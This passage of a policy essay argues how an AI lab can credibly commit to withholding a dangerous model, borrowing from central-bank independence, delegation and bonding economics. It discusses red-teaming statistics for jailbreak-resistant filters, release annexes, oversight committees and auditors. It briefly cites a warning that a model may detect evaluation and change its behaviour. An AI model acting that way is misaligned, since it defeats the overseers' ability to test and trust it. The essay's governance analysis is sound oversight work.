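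Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The commitment is triggered if a model can advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person is assumed to have perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. People who think the ability will never appear can accept this as readily as people who expect it soon, because if it never appears, the developer will have paid for little more than tests.

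Developers can't run the most direct test, which would be to have novices try to build the weapon with the model's help, so they use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tasks is probably far from having the dangerous ability, but one that does well may or may not have it. The tests are therefore good for clearing weak models but much less useful for a model that a lab has withheld because it is strong. Evidence for releasing such a model has to come from the protections around it.

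#### The safeguards pass a named test

Karnofsky suggests judging safeguards by red-teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to make the model misbehave and approves the safeguards only if it can't. A government institute or an independent company can do the red-teaming if the lab gives it enough access. The lab can meet the condition by building better filters, which is what the public wants it to do.

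The lab can also make the condition easier to meet by choosing lenient testers, giving them little time or training the filters on the test itself. Even a fair test can't show that the filters always work. If 300 independent attempts to get round them all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, an attacker who tries a thousand times will almost certainly get through.

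#### Defenders have repaired what the model could attack

People outside the lab have most of the evidence about whether flaws have been fixed. The owners of a program know whether they have published a fix, and government agencies and security firms can estimate how many machines have installed it. The lab can speed up repairs by giving defenders the model and paying for some of the work. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by 22 May 2026.

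But the lab also draws up the list of flaws. It could leave out those that are hard to repair, or count a flaw as repaired once a fix exists, even though users who haven't installed the fix remain exposed. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. A high percentage can also be misleading, since repairing 95% of 10,000 flaws leaves 500. Because every new search finds more flaws, a lab that promises to wait for all of them to be repaired may wait forever. The lab should give an outsider a fixed list when the promise begins.

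#### A rival releases an equal model

The promise could end when a rival sells a model that matches M1, the withheld model. Anyone who can buy the rival's model can test it, so this condition is easy to check afterward. The lab can't honestly meet the condition itself, though it may provoke a rival to launch by hinting at its own launch. The easiest way for the lab to get around the condition is to choose which abilities are compared. A rival's model may match M1 at writing software but be far worse at attacking it, so the lab has to name the dangerous ability on which the two must be equal.

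#### A date arrives

Anyone can check whether a calendar date has passed, voters and customers can remember it, and the lab can't bring it forward. But the date's arrival doesn't show that release has become safer. The Bank of England preferred a threshold to a date for this reason, as it wanted people to understand how its policy depended on the economy. For a lab, a date works best as the latest point at which the promise expires or comes up for renewal, in case the other conditions are badly designed. Because a lab could wait for the date without improving its safeguards, it should have to publish its test results before the promise expires.

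### When one lab's release frees another

Existing frameworks have mostly used the rival condition to loosen safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

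The escape clause in Anthropic's earlier policy was easier to invoke, since it required only that a rival be on track to reach a dangerous ability soon without equivalent protection. Karnofsky's primer likewise suggests an escape clause that applies if a developer outside the system is "close to building more capable models than ours".

A clause that lets the lab release its model once a rival has a similar one is prudent if the rival's model is on general release, can do the same harm, and has weaker protections or none. Withholding then costs the lab sales and protects hardly anyone. The clause is less prudent if the rival's model has good filters, because a second model gives attackers a second set of filters to try. It makes no sense if the lab withheld its model because the model misbehaved.

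Suppose Lab A and Lab B are each withholding an equally dangerous model, and each has a policy that allows release once the other is close to releasing. Lab A hears a rumour that Lab B is preparing a launch, so it prepares its own. Lab B had planned nothing, but it now has proof that Lab A is close to a release. Both models go on sale, although neither lab would have moved first and each can show that it followed its own policy.

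If the clause requires an actual general release, a rumour can no longer end the promise. Neither lab can release first without breaking its promise, so both promises hold until a third developer releases such a model. That may happen soon. If a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing such a model within six months, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

The labs can still free each other from their promises gradually. One launches a filtered model, the other treats it as equal and launches its own with slightly weaker filters, and the first then relaxes its filters. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would prevent this, because a lab could never respond to a filtered model with a less filtered one. But each lab judges for itself whose filters are stricter, and is likely to overrate its own.

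### The condition for releasing a Mythos-class model

In April, Anthropic made wider access to Mythos-class models depend on sufficient safeguards, but it gave no figure for what would count as sufficient and named nobody else who had to agree. In June, the company announced that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release", as quoted by PYMNTS.

Penn told Axios that Fable 5 had gone through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and "external adversarial testing", but she did not name the external testers or give their results. She said the filters were "deliberately more conservative" than necessary and would also block some legitimate scientific and security work. This is some evidence of care, since a company interested only in sales would not want to turn away paying customers. But a filter that blocks many harmless requests can still miss harmful ones.

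External testing is much more useful when the testers can stop a release. If they could only advise, Anthropic could have gone ahead after a bad result and published much the same announcement. The safeguards may well have been good enough in June, but the condition was flawed because nobody outside the company could have shown that they weren't.

### A model clause

The invented lab can do better with an annex like this. The numbers are again illustrative. The certifier should be someone who gains nothing from a release.

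1. The company may put M1 on general release before 1 September 2027 only under paragraph 2 or paragraph 3. A condition that holds permits a release and never requires one.
2. *Safeguards and repairs.* The certifier has made 600 attempts, by methods of its own choosing, to obtain a working attack from M1 with its filters on, and has succeeded no more than three times. It has also confirmed that, for at least 95% of the serious flaws on a list it received when the promise began, nine in ten affected machines have installed a fix.
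3. *Rival release.* Another developer's model has been on general release for 30 days and, in the form that the public can use, produces 50 or more working attacks on the named test. M1's filters must be at least as strict as that model's, in the certifier's judgement. Plans, leaks and restricted access do not count, and neither does a release that the other developer justified by pointing to this company's conduct.
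4. *Notice.* The company publishes the certifier's report, without details that would help attackers, and then waits 30 days before a release under paragraph 2, or seven days under paragraph 3.
5. *Failed tests.* The company publishes any failure within seven days. It may repeat the test after 60 days, with changed safeguards and new tasks, but no more than twice. After a third failure, paragraph 2 lapses.
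6. *After release.* If the certifier repeats the test and M1 fails, the company withdraws general access within 24 hours.

The limit on repeats makes weak filters less likely to pass by luck. Suppose attackers succeed in 1% of attempts, which the lab and the certifier both consider too many. If the attempts are independent, filters this weak have a 15% chance of passing the test. With three tries the chance rises to 39%, and with ten it would be 80%, so a lab that could test as often as it liked and publish only the success would almost always get its certificate eventually. Even with the limit, the chance of weak filters passing may be too high, and a stricter certifier could require more attempts per test or allow fewer successful attacks. The limit rarely hurts good filters, since those that attackers beat in only 0.2% of attempts pass the first time in about 97% of cases.

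Paragraph 2 combines filters with repairs because either may fail. An attacker who gets past the filters does less damage if the fixes are installed on most machines. Users who are slow to update could delay a release for months. The end date limits this delay.

The notice period gives researchers time to dispute the report and defenders a last warning. In the example, it also costs the lab about $300 million, or one month of the sales it would make before rivals catch up. Seven days' notice is enough after a rival's release because the public already faces the danger, and a longer wait would mostly cause the lab to lose customers to the rival.

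Paragraph 6 works only while the lab keeps the weights on its own servers. If the lab wanted to publish the weights, the annex would need a far stricter test beforehand, with the filters off, because a failed test after publication would come too late.

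## Choosing who can reverse the decision

Under the annex for M1, a certifier judges whether the model's filters are good enough, but the annex does not specify who can appoint or dismiss the certifier or rewrite the annex. If the lab's chief executive can do all of these, outsiders still have to guess what the chief executive will want next spring. Many governments dealt with the same problem by giving control of interest rates to a central bank that ministers could not easily instruct. Economists call this delegation, and since the 1980s they have argued about whether it makes promises more believable or only shifts the doubt to someone else.

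### A cautious banker or a fined one

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In Barro and Gordon's game, a government with a = 1 and b = 10 produces inflation of b/a, or 10%. A banker who gives inflation five times as much weight chooses 10/5, or 2%. People know the banker's views, so they expect 2%. Measured by the government's own preferences, the loss falls from 50 to 2.

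The ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who cared only about inflation would be the best choice if conditions never changed, but Rogoff found that such a banker lets employment vary too much when large supply shocks hit the economy.

A small change to the game gives a similar result. Suppose b, the benefit of surprise inflation, is equally likely to be 5 (good times) or 15 (bad times), and people form their expectations before they know which times are coming. The government would like higher inflation in bad times than in good times. It does best with a banker whose weight is a(1 + m²/s²), where m is the average of b and s² is its variance. Here m is 10 and s² is 25, so the best weight is 5.

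Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, tied the banker's pay to actual inflation instead of changing the banker's preferences. In the game, a fine of 10 for each point of inflation cancels the average temptation but leaves the banker free to respond when b rises or falls. The table compares the arrangements, where a negative cost is a gain.

| Who sets inflation | Inflation in good times | Inflation in bad times | Average cost to the government |
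|---|---|---|---|
| The government, choosing afresh each time | 5% | 15% | 37.5 |
| Nobody, because a rule fixes it at zero | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rogoff's banker, with a weight of 5 | 1% | 3% | −2.5 |
| Walsh's banker, fined 10 a point | −5% | 5% | −12.5 |

The simple fine works only if the banker otherwise wants what society wants. If not, the contract has to become more complicated, as *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* points out. *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that governments can also get the same result by replacing the fine with a suitably low inflation target. New Zealand went "a fair way" towards putting Walsh's idea into practice, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*.

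A lab can borrow from both. In the earlier example, a release could cost the public up to $3 billion or benefit it by up to $1 billion. A lab that stands to gain $1.8 billion from the release would leave the public $0.28 billion worse off on average. A committee that sees the same evidence but has no share in the gain would release the model only when the public benefits, leaving the public $0.125 billion better off on average. A very cautious committee that requires a public benefit of at least $0.5 billion would still leave the public about $0.09 billion better off, so in this example too much caution does far less harm than a stake in the sales.

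Under Walsh's approach, the committee's members could receive a fee that they forfeit if a model they cleared later fails the certifier's test. Members might then refuse every release to protect their fee, so they should also face a penalty if the certifier finds that they blocked a model that met all the conditions.

### Whoever delegates can take the power back

The economist Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts with central banks "merely relocate" the motive for breaking a promise. A government that would gain from surprise inflation would also gain from waiving the banker's fine, or from replacing a stubborn banker with an obliging one. Likewise, a lab's board that wants to sell M1 can dissolve the committee blocking the sale.

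Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, took the objection further. In his model, the government announces a penalty for the banker, people set wages, and the government may then change the penalty but suffers a loss if it does. Rotondi (2000), a reply with the same main title, sets out the formulas. If the game is played once, a larger loss from changing the penalty lowers inflation, but to zero only if that loss outweighs everything else the government cares about.

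If the game repeats, that cost can make the promise less believable. Suppose people respond to a breach with one period of distrust. A government that sets policy itself can sustain zero inflation if its discount factor, the measure of its patience, is at least 1/Λ. Λ is a number above 1 that rises with the government's interest in extra output and with the power of surprise inflation to produce it. A government that delegates needs a discount factor of at least

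(1 + φΛ²)/(Λ + φΛ²)

where φ measures how costly it is to change the banker's terms. If Λ is 2 and φ is 1, delegation cuts inflation in the one-off game by four-fifths, but raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.83. During a period of distrust, the banker still keeps inflation fairly low, so the government has less to fear from losing people's trust. A lab with a respected committee might also get away with more, if customers and officials assume that the committee will limit the damage after a broken promise.

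Several economists have defended delegation. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, replied that the institution only has to be hard to change for as long as existing wage contracts last. A lab can use this argument. After a little over three months, the hypothetical lab has more to lose than to gain by breaking its word, so a board that needs four months to remove the committee has no reason to try. A two-month delay would be too short.

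Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, attribute such delays to the need for separate branches of government to agree before the arrangement can be rewritten. This requirement slows the change, reduces the gain from it or prevents it. They give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. A lab has no constitution, but it can write a rule into its corporate charter, give powers to a trust or make commitments to a regulator.

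Rotondi replies that Jensen left out the banker's reputation. A central banker with a long career ahead may want to be known for keeping inflation low whatever the government does. If people believe the banker, the government has less to gain by interfering, so the barrier to interfering can be high without being prohibitive. This favours committee members, such as academics or former regulators, whose standing depends on people outside the lab.

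Another group of economists found that delegation helps if the public can see the terms on which the government delegated, even when it can't fully observe policy. Jensen answered that the benefit then comes from the transparency. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff similarly pointed out that a government could secretly compensate the banker for the fine in the contract. A lab could secretly compensate the members with consulting work, a research grant or a job after the promise ends, so it should publish everything it pays them and bar them from working for it for some years afterwards.

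### What central bank independence achieved

The theory predicts lower inflation where politicians have less control over monetary policy. Alesina and Summers tested this in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), using data from sixteen industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. They combined two earlier indexes to score each central bank's independence from 1 to 4, giving the Federal Reserve 3.5. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation, while growth, unemployment and real interest rates showed little relation to independence.

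The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) gives inflation by decade and scores from one of the two indexes, the one by the economists Robin Bade and Michael Parkin.

| Country | Independence, 1 to 4 | Average inflation, 1970s | Average inflation, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| United States | 3 | 7.1% | 5.6% |
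| United Kingdom | 2 | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Spain | 1 | 14.1% | 10.6% |

Walsh's survey *Central bank independence* (2005) reports an estimate, based on 1970s data, that average inflation was four percentage points lower with a central bank as independent as Germany's Bundesbank than with one as independent as the Bank of England was then.

But Alesina and Summers relied on charts that compared independence with one outcome at a time. In a 1997 study that the Congressional Research Service describes, Jeffrey Fuhrer made the same comparison for their countries and found that the independence index alone explained only about 8% of the variation in inflation. Once he accounted for other economic conditions, the relation was no longer statistically significant. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron also found that independence played little role after they accounted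 for other causes of inflation.

The economist Adam Posen argued that countries where powerful groups oppose inflation have both low inflation and independent central banks, because those groups demand both. A government that copies the law without having such supporters should therefore expect little from it. Posen considered the financial sector the most important of these groups. Alesina disputed his findings, but the argument raises the practical question of who would object loudly, and harm the lab by doing so, if it dissolved its committee. Customers who want the withheld model probably wouldn't object.

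The Congressional Research Service also looked at which parts of the indexes mattered. Limits on the central bank's duty to lend to the government accounted for most of the effect, while rules on who appoints the governors and for how long had little measurable effect. A government that wants to print money needs the bank to lend it, so a bank that may refuse can stop it. The equivalent for a lab is a committee that must approve the model's release. The finding suggests giving a committee that power before working out how its members are appointed.

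### Independence in law and in practice

A central bank's legal independence can be a very poor guide to its actual independence. Greece's central bank scored 0.55 out of 1 on the best-known index of legal independence, above the Federal Reserve's 0.48, yet Greek inflation averaged 20% in the 1980s. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, who devised the index, point out that actual independence also depends on informal arrangements, the quality of the bank's research department and the personalities of key people.

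For developing countries, economists often measure central bank independence by how quickly governors lose their jobs. Countries with faster turnover had higher inflation. *Central bank independence* notes that this may be because politicians removed governors who resisted them, or because they removed governors who had failed to control inflation.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared countries by how far other institutions limited what the executive could do. Central bank independence came with lower inflation mainly in countries with intermediate limits. Where the limits were already strong, there was little left to fix, and where they were weak, rulers could usually ignore the reform. Zimbabwe gave its central bank greater independence and a single inflation objective in 1995, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary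 policy. The study can't separate the effect of independence from the effects of other anti-inflation measures that governments took at the same time.

A law that successfully restricts one policy can also lead a government to use another instead. In Argentina and Colombia, inflation fell after the central bank became independent in the early 1990s, but government spending rose as a share of national income. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a seesaw effect and find some evidence of it in other countries. Similarly, a lab whose committee can block only a general release may respond by adding hundreds of approved partners or using the model more itself. The committee's powers should therefore cover every limit in the promise.

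Events at the Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026 tested the legal protection of officials from dismissal in a country with strong courts. US law lets a president dismiss a Fed governor only "for cause". President Trump spent much of 2025 demanding far lower interest rates. In May the Supreme Court let him keep members of two other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals, but described the Fed as a different kind of body. In August he announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over claims, which she disputed, about her mortgage applications. Lower courts kept her in office while the case continued, and the Supreme Court heard it in January 2026.

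That month the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building renovations. He said the real reason was that the Fed had set rates by its own judgement. Former Fed chairs defended him, and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said he would oppose new nominees to the Fed until the matter was settled. Posen would expect this defence, since the Fed had influential supporters as well as a statute.

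The Fed cut its main rate by 0.75 percentage points in late 2025, and the rate was still well above the 1% that Trump had called for. The labour market was weakening, so the cuts are poor evidence that his pressure worked. But Trump could change the Fed's leadership without winning a dismissal case. Powell's term as chair was due to end in May 2026, and Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed him. A lab that can't dismiss its committee can likewise wait for the members' terms to expire, so those terms should last longer than the promise.

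### Testing a lab's own body

Tucker (2016) argues in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be “Emergency Institutions”?* that a democracy should hand a task to an independent agency only if society has settled what it wants, can state the goal clearly and would otherwise struggle to keep its word. Tucker adds that the task should not require the agency to make major choices about who gains and who loses. Deciding whether M1 has met the conditions in its annex fits this description fairly well, but deciding whether society should have such models at all does not, and five people chosen by a company should not make that decision.

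Economists distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose a policy's goals, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve them. The Bank of England has only the second, because the government sets its inflation target. A lab's committee should likewise be able to apply the published promise but not loosen it. A captured committee could then still misjudge the evidence, but it couldn't change the standard.

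Outsiders should first ask who appoints and dismisses the committee's members, and who pays for their work. Britain and New Zealand have independent bodies that check their governments' progress on climate change. Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022) notes that a government could weaken them by cutting their budgets or refusing to fill seats, although this might do it serious political damage. A lab could do either with much less publicity. It can protect the committee by paying its whole budget in advance and counting an empty seat as a vote against release.

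The committee also needs the power to block a release. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and asks whether a body outside the developer can correct, constrain or halt the system. He rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong on accountability for AI in medical devices. The agency reviews evidence before a device is sold, makes developers justify their products and can withdraw its approval. Rost considers labs' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six.

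A veto is of little use to a committee that sees only what managers choose to show it. Members need the test results, including failed runs, and the right to question the staff who produced them. Rost warns that even full access may not be enough if a model can detect when it is being evaluated and change its behaviour. The committee should be able to order its own tests and to refuse a release when the results are unclear.

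If the committee can publish its findings, the lab's customers and critics can react before a release. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (Persson and Tabellini, 2024) considers accountability for results at least as important as finding the best policy rule, which has received far more attention. The committee should therefore publish each decision with its reasons, holding back only details that would help attackers. It should publish approvals as well as refusals, so that outsiders can tell if it approves everything.

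Finally, outsiders should check who can abolish the committee and how long that would take. This check applies McCallum's objection. A board that created the committee by resolution can usually abolish it with another resolution.

### Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's committee and the new auditors

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't simply replace them. Their main power is to elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board. This arrangement doesn't let them veto a release. If they disagreed with one, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model could launch before they succeeded. The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to share its reasoning with the Trust before releasing certain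 models, but the chief executive and another company officer made the decision.

A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a safeguard in case the experiment failed. The provision gives the final say to people who profit from sales. If it survived the company's stock market listing in November 2026, those people include investors who bought their shares for the return. The Trust therefore protects fairly well against a reckless chief executive, but much less well against owners who agree they want the revenue.

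Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been able to delay a release over safety concerns since 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that strengthened the committee. It is part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it can halt a release even if the release meets the company's own thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but not sit on that board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

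These undertakings answer part of McCallum's objection, because OpenAI can't take the power back without a state official learning of it. But when the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. One of them was Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The Foundation also held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, so withholding a model reduces the value of the committee's own parent. Rogoff's remedy would be to choose members who care less about that value than their colleagues do. Outsiders will learn more about how independent the committee is if it ever publicly stops a release that the company's managers wanted. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems gave the public explanation, which suggests that managers agreed with the decision, so it didn't test the committee's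 independence.

Most recently, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check against.

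Unlike Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's committee, an auditor could give outsiders a regular check of the company's records by someone who works elsewhere. But the company hires the auditor and, unless the contract prevents it, can hire a more agreeable one next year. An auditor also can't block a release unless the company has bound itself to wait for a clean report. The invented lab could address both problems by naming its auditor as the certifier for M1 and giving up the right to replace it before the promise ends.

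### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

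Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. Similarly, high turnover among central bank governors may reflect political interference or poor performance. Three dismissals are also far too few to establish a pattern.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, the case exposes a weakness in outside evaluation. An evaluator learns much from the company's staff, but the company decides what they may tell it and can dismiss them for saying too much. Other employees may now share less to be safe, whatever the company intended. A lab can reduce the problem by agreeing in writing what its evaluator may see, and by letting any employee answer the evaluator's questions without asking a manager first. Someone outside the company should settle any dispute over confidentiality before anyone loses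 a job.

### Guarding against the next managers

The people who make a promise may be trustworthy and still leave before it ends. Stokey thinks many of the worst policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure by special interests, rather than from well-meaning governments tempted to break their word. She uses an example about taxes to show how a rule can help. When a short-sighted government needs money, it taxes people's savings heavily. If people expect this, they stop investing. A far-sighted government can keep them investing only by treating savers especially well while it is in power, which it must fund by taxing wages more.

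A simple cap on the tax on savings does slightly worse than the best policy of a government that is certain to be far-sighted. But it limits what a short-sighted government can do, and in Stokey's example it is the better choice once the chance of having such a government exceeds 40%. That figure depends on her assumptions and isn't a precise estimate for labs, but the reasoning still applies, because a well-chosen rule restricts a bad manager much more than a good one. Stokey adds that a bad government can do more damage when investments last a long time. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so the case for a rule is strongest there.

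A rule that is hard to change also preserves its authors' mistakes. Verfassungsblog recommends more careful deliberation before anyone adopts such a rule, and a way out afterwards. The annex for M1 already has its exits, so the invented lab can make the rest of the arrangement difficult to alter. It could add these paragraphs:

7. *Panel.* The company may release M1 early only if at least three members of a five-person panel agree that the conditions hold. The panel also approves any new partner. Members own no shares in the company and may not work for it until two years after they leave. Their terms run until 1 March 2028, and an empty seat counts as a vote against.
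8. *Removal and money.* Only an arbitrator named in this text may remove a panel member or the certifier, for misconduct and with published reasons. The company pays both budgets in full when the promise begins.
9. *Evidence.* The panel and the certifier may see every test of M1 and question any employee. The company may not punish an employee for answering. The panel publishes its decisions within seven days.
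10. *Changes.* Paragraphs 7 to 9 form part of the company's charter. Shareholders may vote to amend them only after four months' public notice, and M1 stays off general sale in the meantime.

The notice period allows time for the lab's gain from releasing M1 to fall below what it would lose by breaking its word. It would not protect the public from a rushed release in the fifth month if rivals were slower than expected and M1 was still worth a great deal. The panel also has no control over the computers that run M1, so a board willing to break its charter could open access before a court intervened, unless someone outside the company held a key needed for release.

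## Posting a bond that is lost if the promise is broken

A board willing to break its charter may still withhold the model if the breach would cost more than the release would earn. A bond, the B in the credibility condition, adds to that cost. The lab hands something of value to an outsider and gets it back only if it keeps the promise. No AI lab is publicly known to have posted a bond for a promise to withhold a model, so the evidence must come from other fields, such as company debt and mining.

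### Wages, profits and hostages

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government can keep its enforcers from taking bribes. Suppose a police officer is offered a $10,000 bribe and has a one in four chance of being caught. If dismissal would cost the officer more than $40,000, the bribe isn't worth taking. The government can create such a loss by paying officers more than they could earn elsewhere, and can recover the expense by charging recruits an entrance fee. Officers earn the fee back over an honest career but lose it if they are dismissed, so it works as a bond.

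A company's future profits can serve as the bond. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes a firm that could sell shoddy goods at the price of good ones. Buyers discover the quality only after buying, but then they tell everyone, and nobody buys from the firm again. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products, the firm has no future profits to lose, so it cheats. It stays honest only if the price includes a margin large enough that it would lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating once. At an interest rate of 5% per period, cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than 21 times the profit of an ordinary period. Klein and Leffler call the margin "protection money" that customers pay.

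These future profits are part of the lab's reputation, R, but they protect a promise of quality better than a promise to withhold a model. Buyers of shoddy goods leave because the breach hurt them, whereas many of a lab's customers would be glad to get the withheld model. Klein and Leffler add that anything a firm has paid for and can't resell also acts as collateral, including long contracts with suppliers. The labs' huge contracts for computing power are collateral of this kind, since a lab that lost its customers would still owe the money, but these contracts also add to G.

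Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) studies how companies support a bargain by giving each other hostages. It associates such commitments with specialised investments that can't be undone, and describes them as reciprocal, unlike threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Two labs could each post a bond with the same outsider, so neither would have to fear being the only one to withhold its model. They would need legal advice first, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals not to sell something.

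A hostage is useless if the person who gave it can bear the loss, or if the holder won't carry out the threat. In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as a guarantee that John would surrender a castle. John used the delay to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. A lab's bond therefore has to be large enough that losing it would hurt the lab, and whoever holds it should have no choice about paying it out after a breach.

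### How large the bond has to be

The simplest rule comes from Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*. A bond deters cheating if it is at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the probability of detection. The invented lab would gain $1.8 billion by releasing its model, and the world would recognise the breach with probability 0.8, so the lab must stand to lose $2.25 billion. Its reputation accounts for $1 billion of this, and the bond has to supply the rest:

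B ≥ G/p − R = 1.8/0.8 − 1 = 1.25

The lab therefore needs a bond of at least $1.25 billion. If everyone were certain to recognise a breach, $0.8 billion would be enough. It may be more realistic to assume that the person who judges the bond is certain to find the breach, but the public still recognises it only with probability 0.8. The expected loss of reputation is then $0.8 billion, and the bond has to be $1 billion.

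The lab doesn't have to tie up the whole sum for long. Its gain from a release falls by $300 million a month as rivals catch up, so the bond can shrink as well.

| Months since the promise began | Gain from a release, G | Smallest sufficient bond | Amount the lab can get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.8 billion | $1.25 billion | – |
| 1 | $1.5 billion | $0.875 billion | $375 million |
| 2 | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $375 million |
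| 3 | $0.9 billion | $0.125 billion | $375 million |
| 4 | $0.6 billion | None | $125 million |

If the lab could have earned an extra ten percentage points a year by using the money elsewhere, locking it up on this schedule costs about $23 million. A lab that means to keep its promise pays only that, while one that plans an early release risks the full $1.25 billion. An opportunistic lab would therefore either refuse to post the bond or post it and then find the promise worth keeping, and either result is better for outsiders than having only the lab's word.

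The schedule assumes that rivals catch up within six months. If they slow down and take nine, G, the lab's gain from a release, starts at $2.7 billion, and the bond should have been $2.375 billion. After three months the lab would still gain $1.8 billion from a release but would already have recovered nine-tenths of its bond. The repayments should therefore depend on evidence that rivals are catching up as well as on the time elapsed.

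A bond can work where reputation fails, because a lab that breaks its promise loses the money even if it will never need people to trust it again. But a lab that expects a permanent lead over all competitors might value a release at hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could not post a cash bond that large.

### Bonds on climate targets

Companies have tried something similar on a large scale with sustainability-linked bonds. These are bonds in the financial sense, loans that investors can trade, but the interest rate usually rises if the borrower misses a public target by a set date. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first one in 2019. Enel aimed to cut its power generation emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023. Its *Sustainability-linked financing report* shows that emissions were still at 229 grams in 2022, and Enel missed the target.

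The interest rate on about $11 billion of bonds then rose by a quarter of a percentage point, which will cost Enel roughly €83 million, according to Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the rate rose anyway. Investors welcomed the news, and the affected bonds outperformed Enel's other bonds by 0.59% on average, according to the pensions magazine IPE.

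The published figure and fixed date left little room to dispute whether the penalty was due, but the penalty looks too small to be much of a deterrent. BNN Bloomberg (2024) puts the yearly cost to Enel at around €25 million. Greece's Public Power Corporation agreed to a rate increase twice as large on €775 million of debt, and missing its 2022 target cost it about €4 million a year, according to S&P Global (2023). The invented lab would need $500 billion of debt to lose $1.25 billion within a year through a quarter-point increase.

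In *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) use a model much like the credibility condition to show that, in theory, the penalty for missing a target has to be large relative to the cost of meeting it. They also find that companies reduce their carbon intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than other firms after issuing such a bond, and conclude that the average penalty is probably large enough. But companies choose whether to issue these bonds, and those that already plan to cut emissions have the most reason to do so. The penalty may therefore explain little of the difference, although investors could still learn something about a company's plans from its decision to accept one.

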